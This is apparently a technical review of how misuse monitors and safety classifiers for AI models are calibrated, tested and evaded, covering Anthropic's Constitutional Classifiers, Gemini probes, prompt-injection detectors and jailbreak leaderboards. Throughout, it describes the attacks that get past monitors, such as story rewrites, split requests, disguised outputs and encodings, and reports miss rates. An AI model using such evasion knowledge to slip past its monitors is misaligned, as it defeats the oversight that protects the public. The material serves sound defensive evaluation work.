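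Some alarms came only slightly too early to count. The monitor that judged the conversation's intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Allowing alarms up to four messages early raised timing credit by 0.14 to 0.27 for the five designs that Pramod and colleagues examined. They read 21 early alarms and found that many concerned preparatory steps, but one came before anything harmful had appeared.

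A larger monitor improved timing only slightly on these attacks. For the design that read the whole history and judged the current action, timing credit rose from 0.47 with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 0.52 with a 27-billion-parameter one. On prompt injection, the same increase in size raised it from 0.26 to 0.94.

The start of the harm window is also uncertain. Language models labelled it for the attacks spread over several requests, and the labels from two of them matched exactly in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts that both labelled. One model wrote all the agents' messages, so real conversations may be less predictable.

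Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful transcripts that were identical up to a chosen point, where the agent refused instead of continuing. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most of the models tested. The benchmark counts these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful.

An operator looking for users with harmful aims might want some of those alarms, but checking them takes time that reviewers could spend on requests the model answered.

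The 10% limit on false alarms is generous. When Pramod and colleagues lowered it to 2%, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold because too many harmless transcripts scored at the top of the scale.

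## Alarm thresholds when attacks change

An operator has to choose a threshold from past data, but attackers can change what they send at any time. Statistical methods can limit one kind of error as long as new traffic resembles past traffic.

### Calibrating a single cut-off

If an operator picks the threshold that 5% of a set of harmless responses cross, the false alarm rate on new responses tends to be slightly higher than 5%, because the threshold was fitted to that set. Conformal risk control corrects for this. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to a monitor that stops the response at the first score above a fixed threshold. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, calls this CRC Monitor.

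Under this rule, only the highest score in each calibration response matters. If *k* of the *n* harmless calibration responses would raise an alarm, a threshold is acceptable when

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the chosen limit on false alarms. The method takes the lowest acceptable threshold. With 100 harmless responses and a limit of 5%, four false alarms give 5/101, or 4.95%, and five give 5.94%, so the method allows only four. If the six highest peaks are 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.70, the alarm goes off at any score above 0.74.

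The added ones account for the next response. If it comes from the same kind of traffic as the other 100, its peak is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. The response raises a false alarm only if its peak ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/101.

The method therefore limits the probability that a harmless response triggers an alarm at any point, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In this example, the true FPR would be above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets, and above 8% for about 9%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the FPR within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. At 95% confidence, it would allow at most one false alarm among the 100 responses. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit also comes from the stricter guarantee, while the averaged one needs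 only 19.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Both versions assume that the calibration data and the new traffic are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee covers only harmless responses, so it still holds under a new kind of attack, however far recall falls, but not after a change in harmless traffic.

An operator can instead calibrate on harmful responses and limit the miss rate, using the same formula with *k* as the number of misses. This guarantee no longer holds once attackers send something unlike the calibration attacks. If the monitor's score is poor, it can meet a low limit only by flagging almost everything. In tests on agents' tool calls, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports that a nearly uninformative score required 84% over-intervention. A threshold set under one attack condition and then used unchanged under others let through an average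 of 4.8% of the violations it was meant to prevent, and 60% in the worst case.

Calibration cannot improve the score itself. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful responses on FineHarm, where the scorer had been trained on the same kind of data. Recall stayed below 80% when they used Llama Guard's score on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports recall of about 32% on those conversations with a 20% false alarm limit, compared with 54% for e-valuator, a more complex monitor that uses the whole history of scores.

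CRC Monitor and e-valuator both let through an average of about 76% of each of these harmful conversations, if missed conversations count as running to the end. Among the conversations each monitor catches, CRC Monitor raises the alarm earlier, after an average of 26% of the conversation compared with 55% for e-valuator.

### Detecting a change in the scores

A separate detector can monitor traffic for changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed set of earlier scores. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 5% of the earlier scores and 40% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 0.35. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

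The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased requests, public jailbreaks and prompts with optimised suffixes. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of the new kind. An alarm counted as valid if it came after the change and the detector raised no alarm on a matching harmless stream. The detector raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of runs. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, though it varied with the classifier and the kind of change. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma.

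The 86.8% is the share of changes detected, not recall on harmful prompts. The changes were also easier to detect because traffic switched at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the detector caught the change at least 80% of the time only when the new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A CUSUM detector reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Even 4% is 400 times the earlier illustrative rate of 1 harmful request in 10,000.

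False alarms occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless streams, depending on the classifier. These rates are probably too low, because the harmless streams overlapped with those used for calibration. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a more varied mixture that included creative writing and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on that mixture lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM gave conflicting results, with a false alarm rate near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

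The detector can also raise an alarm when the classifier isn't failing. In one condition, Leong hid harmful passages inside long texts, but the system cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two thirds of them. The detector still raised alarms because the harmless surrounding text looked different.

Missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm. Leong used 22 attacks that had made DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe. The attack prompts scored like ordinary harmless prompts, and the detector monitoring DeBERTa missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

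Comparing two classifiers' scores helps catch attacks that one of them misses. Llama Guard's scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to expose 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had let through. An attacker who can optimise against both classifiers may still evade them. When Leong tried this on two closely related classifiers, 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first scored as unsafe got past both.

After an alarm, conformal methods can in principle adapt by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a classifier to separate old prompts from new ones using the safety classifiers' activations. Using activations from three of the four safety classifiers, it separated them perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The method produced no warning of the failure. Compressing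 the activations to 32 numbers fixed much of the problem for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on public jailbreaks. However, the calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, a change that reweighting is not designed to correct.

### Jailbreaks from an unseen source

Leong's detector responds to any change in the scores. In October 2026, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, asked a narrower question: whether a stream of attack prompts comes from an attack method the operator already knows. Their detector, Persist-3, reads the protected model's activations before it responds. For each known method, it measures how far a new prompt is from that method's typical prompts and calculates

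*p* = (1 + calibration prompts at least as far away) ÷ (*n* + 1)

A small *p* is evidence against that method. If 3 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away, *p* is 0.04. Persist-3 averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts for each known method and keeps the smallest average. This value is high only when every known method fits badly, which suggests a new one. The alarm goes off after three values in a row above the threshold. A second detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

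Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four protected models, leaving out one method at a time as the unseen source. Each main test stream had 1,000 attack prompts, and the attacks changed halfway through. They also replayed cached attacks on Llama 2 to see how much the detectors would add to two existing defences, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. In this replay, an alarm sent that prompt and every later one to a stricter review.

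| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to an unseen method detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| False alarms, one known method throughout | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| False alarms, switch between known methods | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks blocked, MTK (39.7% alone) | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Extra prompts escalated, MTK | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Successful attacks blocked, Prompt Guard 2 (30.4% alone) | 37.4% | 40.0% |
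| Extra prompts escalated, Prompt Guard 2 | 12.1% | 16.1% |

Persist-3's decision depends on the last 12 prompts, so the old attack method stops affecting it after 12 prompts from the new one. This 12-prompt window is not a measure of its average detection delay. Qian and colleagues treat measured delays as descriptive only, because those delays exclude switches that the monitor missed.

The detection rate rose with a new method's distance from the closest known method, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. If a new method produces the same distribution of *p* values as a known one, no detector that uses only those values can tell them apart, however long it runs.

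The false alarm figures are hard to apply to a public service because the streams contained only attack prompts. A false alarm here means mistaking a known attack for a new one, so the figures don't measure how many harmless users the stricter review would affect. To use the detector as tested, an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which the original monitor was already doing poorly. Even with SR-DKW added, half of the originally successful attacks got past MTK and 60% got past Prompt Guard 2.

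### Misses that a lower threshold does not recover

If a new attack scores just below the threshold, lowering the threshold a little will catch it. *Confidently Wrong* examines prompt injections that score far below it. Its author, Md Anas Biswas, tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it there for all other inputs.

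The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts. They did much worse on documents with a planted instruction to change the model's output, for example by translating or encoding it. The table also gives the miss rate after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless documents.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed after reset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
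| ProtectAI-v2 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100.0% | 0.59 |

The original thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028, and the missed attacks scored even lower. Many harmless documents had similar or higher scores, so lowering the threshold would add false alarms at least as quickly as it caught attacks. ProtectAI-v2 was already flagging a larger share of the harmless documents than of the attacks. The correct threshold for a 1% FPR was higher than the original one, so the reset increased the misses.

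The detectors seem to respond to harmful wording rather than to the planted instruction. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. The added length did not cause the drop, since an instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding.

A language model used as a judge was an exception. It missed 80.5% of these attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, but its AUROC was 0.91, meaning it still ranked most attacks above most harmless documents. A lower threshold should help in this case.

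Biswas emphasises that the detectors gave missed attacks an average probability of being safe of at least 0.99. This is partly a result of the thresholds, since any attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 must have a safe probability above 0.996. Missed attacks also scored, on average, 2 to 30 times below the threshold, which is stronger evidence that the misses were not borderline. A system that sends only borderline scores to a second check would therefore let most of them through.

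Biswas ran the injections on two small Qwen models. Attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The smallest detector caught too few attacks for a useful comparison. Misses here seem unrelated to whether an attack would work, whereas Karne's monitors missed requests that the model answered more often than requests it refused. Overall recall is therefore a fair estimate of recall on the attacks that work.

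Automatic rewriting raised the 86M detector's miss rate from 59.3% to 98.9% on a sample of 91 attacks, but it also weakened the attacks. Of the rewritten versions, 15.4% both passed the detector and worked. In the main test, 23% of unaltered attacks passed the same detector and worked against the same model, so an attacker would gain only by rewriting the attacks that the detector catches.

### Scoring harm and framing separately

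An earlier evaluation, BELLS, separated harmful content from adversarial framing. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, describes it in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. The dataset has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. In January and February 2025, the evaluators tested Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo. They also tested Llama Guard, but only on direct prompts. For comparison, they asked general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, whether each prompt was harmful.

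The general-purpose models did better overall than the specialised systems. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct harmful prompts in some categories, including malware. Prompt Guard missed them partly because Meta built it to detect jailbreaks and injections. LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none that used simple encodings such as base64. Some systems flagged every prompt inside a jailbreak template, even harmless ones such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

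The combined BELLS score can hide this last failure. It weights recall on jailbreaks at 25%, recall on direct harmful prompts at 25%, and avoiding false alarms on direct benign prompts at 50%. A monitor that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would score 0.75, compared with 0.50 for one that never raised an alarm. The separate recall figures would at least show that it misses direct harmful requests.

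## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in production

Anthropic combines several of the monitors described so far in a system that guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The published figures mostly cover compute overhead, refusals and attempts to break the system, so readers can estimate recall only indirectly, if at all.

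### The first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two models that guarded Claude. An input classifier judged the prompt, and an output classifier scored the response at every token and stopped the response once the score crossed a threshold. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models wrote the training examples from this list, so Anthropic could cover a new kind of harm by changing the list and generating new data.

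The classifiers mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work on most of the harmful questions in a field. Someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one helps them less.

In an automated test with chemical-weapons questions, the attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. If every detected attack is blocked, the formula for residual compliance gives a recall of about 95% (1 − 4.4/86) on attacks that the model would otherwise answer. This is one of the few cases in which recall on such requests can be calculated from a company's own figures. But the attacks came from a fixed collection, and nobody adjusted them after seeing which ones failed.

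The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

Before that test, Anthropic had recruited people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. None of their reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few people would have wanted to use it.

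A software fault made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. The monitor had detected the attack but the intervention failed, so the fault lowered *e* in the formula and left *r* unchanged.

### Reading the response in its conversation

The first version classified prompts and responses separately, and attackers later exploited this. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, so the output classifier received text that looked harmless without the prompt. Multi-turn attacks pose a similar problem, because the harm depends on how the messages relate to each other.

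Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers but receive a poor answer. The large difference between the two attacks is concerning because it suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy even less.

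The 2026 version replaces the two classifiers with the one described earlier, which reads the response together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues call it an exchange classifier and found that the existing type of input classifier could fill this role without special training. Reading both texts helps because a scattered request is often easier to recognise once the model starts to reassemble it, and a coded answer is easier to understand next to the instructions for the code.

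The exchange classifier used 50% more compute, mainly because a larger model processed the output, and the later changes were meant to reduce that.

### The first stage limits the whole cascade

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. If the first stage labels an exchange harmless, the second stage never checks it.

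The recall of the whole system is therefore

recall = *r*₁ · *r*₂

where *r*₁ is the first stage's recall and *r*₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges that reach it. If the first stage catches 98% and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 98%. If an attacker finds wording that lowers *r*₁ to 50%, the system cannot catch more than half of those attacks, however good the second stage is.

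These percentages are illustrative because the paper doesn't report recall for either stage in production. The paper's first cascade used a small model for the first stage and a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 for the second. The developers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, and this sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

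The cost is easier to calculate. If *f* is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage,

cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* · cost of stage 2

The small model used about a third as much compute as the second-stage model. Cunningham and colleagues report that, with the second stage's compute set at 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little, so they looked for a first stage that needed less.

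### A linear probe as the first stage

In the final system, a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run, checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The compute formula then gives roughly 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported saving.

The final system uses over 40 times less computing power than the exchange classifier alone. Part of this saving comes from the newer second-stage classifier and its more efficient pipeline, not from the cascade or the probe. Used by itself, that classifier needed about a third as much computing power as the old one.

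In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers. They trained all the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. They compared the monitors using a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This version gives more weight to strict thresholds than ordinary AUROC does.

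| Monitor | Approximate extra computing | Performed about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 0.1% | worse than a classifier 0.6% of the model's size |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | between classifiers of 2% and 9% |
| Last layer of the model, retrained | 4.25% | a classifier of 25% |

The compute estimates for the reused monitors are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The running average avoids the dilution that weakens a plain average on long prompts. Retraining more than one layer did not clearly improve performance.

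Those monitors read only the prompt, and the test prompts came from attackers who had been trying to fool different classifiers. The study therefore did not show how well a probe would detect attacks designed to fool it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought that probes might do worse than separate classifiers against such attacks, partly because a probe depends on the model under attack. Anthropic's summary of the 2026 system, by contrast, describes internal states as much harder to manipulate than outputs. Bosco and Srinivasan's search lowered a probe's detection rate from 100% to 0%, which is a reason to doubt this as a general claim, although the search had access to the probe's scores.

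### Training a probe for unfinished responses

The production probe has to score responses before they are complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin in the same harmless way and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pulls the score for their shared opening towards 0.5. A probe that scores openings this high will either raise many false alarms or need a threshold that misses real harm.

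Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first averaged the probe's raw score, or logit, over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not decide the verdict. In live use, a running average replaces this window because it needs only one stored number. They then weighted the training error at each token:

loss = Σ *wₜ* · error*ₜ*, with *wₜ* proportional to exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*)

Here *z̄ₜ* is the averaged logit and *τ*, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If one position has a logit of 2 and another has −3, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low without much penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, the highest scores get the most weight, so training concentrates on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm.

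Both changes lowered the attack success rate on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, and combining them lowered it further. Reading all of the model's layers also helped. With every monitor set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the small first-stage model from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

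The 1.4% attack success rate is a share of all recorded attempts, including some that would have failed without any monitor. The probe's recall on the remaining attempts could therefore be lower than 98.6%. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor raised an alarm at any point, even if the user would already have read harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the attack success rate look too low.

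### Combining the probe with the classifier

For an exchange that the probe escalates, the final system combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

Either monitor can outweigh the other, but only after escalation. Suppose the system refuses when *z* is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, *z* is −0.25 and the response continues. If the probe gives −0.5, which could still be high enough to escalate, and the classifier gives 4, *z* is 1.53 and the system refuses.

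Karne found that pairs of monitors rarely did better than the best single monitor at the same false positive rate, but Anthropic's pair did much better than either monitor alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two monitors making different mistakes. Their evidence is that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another fine-tuned classifier's scores did. The way the scores are combined may also matter. Averaging lets an extreme score from one monitor decide a case where the other's score is borderline, whereas Karne's main rule gave each monitor its own threshold and divided the false positives between them.

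The improvement in the recorded-attack test is probably a little overstated, because the developers chose the best weights on the same attacks they used to measure it. They report that equal weights did nearly as well for this pair, so the effect is likely small. A more serious limitation is that the combination cannot catch anything the probe fails to escalate, because the second stage sees only 5.5% of traffic.

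### What the 0.05% flag rate measures

Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live exchanges without acting on the scores. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

A flag rate covers all traffic, while a false positive rate covers only harmless traffic. With π again as the share of traffic that is harmful,

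flag rate = π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR

If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and recall is 90%, correct alarms make up 0.009% of traffic. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the FPR is then about 0.041%, and 18% of the flags are correct. If recall is 10%, the same flag rate implies an FPR of 0.049%. The flag rate therefore shows that false alarms are rare, but not what share of harmful exchanges the monitor catches.

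In its summary, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any harmful queries that were correctly refused. The 0.38% was measured differently, as the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons only. In the 2026 paper's comparison on production traffic, the previous generation has a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%.

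### Four systems under human attack

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack each of the four systems in the 2026 paper. They had to find one method that drew detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Production refusals |
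|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rates fall from row to row, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities, and their intervals all overlap. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the previous generation, it would still have had a 15% chance of doing at least this well. The intervals also treat each discovery as independent, but one person's attempts build on each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence for the reduction in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness.

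The test conditions also differed between systems. The systems protected different Claude models, and from the cascade onwards Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. These changes should have made attacks easier to develop, which counts in favour of the later systems.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest discovery of a vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours, the longest such time for any of the four systems. But the final system had only one vulnerability, and a system with 13 will usually have a shorter fastest time even if each is equally hard to find.

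### Why red-teaming does not give a recall figure

The 198,000 attempts are mostly steps in developing an attack, and they include failed ideas, small variations and messages the model would have refused anyway. A method that gets a harmful answer to one question also doesn't count as a vulnerability unless it works on at least six. Finding one vulnerability in these attempts therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers caught 99.9995% of attacks.

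To calculate recall, Anthropic would need a defined set of harmful exchanges that the model would answer and a count of how many the classifiers flagged. Red-teaming does not provide such a set, and its results also depend on who takes part, how much they earn and when they stop.

Estimates of red-teaming hours have similar problems. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each participant was active in the usage logs, then adjusted the total using participants' own reports. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract gives a more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours, close to the bottom of that range.

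The 2026 estimate of 1,736 hours counts time in five-minute blocks. By this estimate, participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so they probably used scripts to send many of them. The estimate counts an hour of automated search the same as an hour of careful thought, though the two may find very different weaknesses.

Results for the two-stage cascade depended on who attacked it. In the paid programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team, which tests safeguards for several companies, had eventually broken every frontier system it tried, but that the work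 had become much harder.

Red-teaming is still the best evidence here about attackers who adapt. It can show that a system has a weakness and how long a particular group took to find it, but it cannot give the value of *r* in the residual floor.

### Google's probes on long and multi-turn prompts

Kramár and colleagues independently tested some of the same ideas on Gemini. Their study concerns cyberattacks, which are harder to detect in one respect because attackers and people defending their own systems often make similar requests. Unlike Anthropic's final system, the Gemini monitors in the study read only the user's input.

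The table compares three of them. The first is a linear probe with the running average that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed. The second is the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and keeps the highest average. The third is Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompt.

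| | Running-average probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
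| Ordinary long prompts | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn talk about security | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The running-average probe has the lowest miss rate on multi-turn attacks, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Its low miss rate mostly reflects how readily it flags conversations in general. This isn't a test of Anthropic's production probe, which uses the newer training method and also reads the response.

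The chosen probe was tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of computer code. A similar probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 87.9% of these attacks. Training that probe on long prompts lowered its miss rate to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. The chosen probe came close to that rate after training only on short prompts.

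Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included them. The chosen probe missed about one in four. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about one in seven but flagged more of the harmless conversations. These rates are uncertain. The harmless test set probably had only 61 multi-turn conversations, since all the false alarm rates for them are multiples of 1/61.

Rewriting each attack as a story defeated the chosen probe 42.5% of the time. Kramár and colleagues first built an attack that adjusted its prompts after each failure, but it did little better than a single rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked that the model's response was still harmful, so these misses count towards the residual floor. Known jailbreaks were easier to catch than the plain requests they contained, perhaps because the added text looked suspicious.

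Here too, a cascade that sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. However, the differences in error were within the margin of uncertainty, and the weighting mostly emphasized false alarms. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

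### Testing whole systems from outside

Outsiders usually have no access to a company's classifiers, so they test the complete service. On 29 July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four models. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which cover CBRN, explosives and cyberattacks.

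In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
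| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area. For the two models with no universal attacks found, finding none in 1,000 random attacks is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 0.3% of such attacks being universal.

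Grading errors make the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak stricter than it appears. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human raters identified. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. One that worked on 90% would have a measured rate of about 69% and would not count as universal. The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the measured number, at least for Gemini and Grok, which accounted for most of the successes in the grading check.

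The attacks were also static, meaning nobody changed them in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches because of their cost, though they note that such searches can work especially well against the strongest systems. So the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't conflict with the outside experts' success against Anthropic's earlier cascade.

FAR.AI's results, like any attack success rate, measure the model and its monitors together. A user can learn from them which service is harder to misuse, but not how much of the difference comes from the monitors.

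Other evaluations focus more on persistent attackers. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that funds its public tests independently of AI developers, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A success rate for single attempts would understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

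### Rating a jailbreak after someone finds it

Counting jailbreaks doesn't show which are clumsy tricks and which are complete bypasses. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to give developers a common way to judge which attacks on their cybersecurity safeguards need attention.

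Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools already available | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual expert guidance | A novice can automate it with little effort |
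| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. The baseline for capability gain changes as ordinary tools improve, so the same jailbreak could receive a lower rating two years later. Anthropic published a similar draft of its own earlier in the year, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again.

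The framework would separate cases that Anthropic's vulnerability count groups together. A method that gets past the classifiers but leaves the model much less capable, as the disguised answers did on GPQA, would score lower than one that preserves the model's full ability. However, the draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advised against relying on it during the comment period, which ran until 21 December. The framework also rates only jailbreaks that someone has found and reported, so it does not account for a classifier's miss rate.
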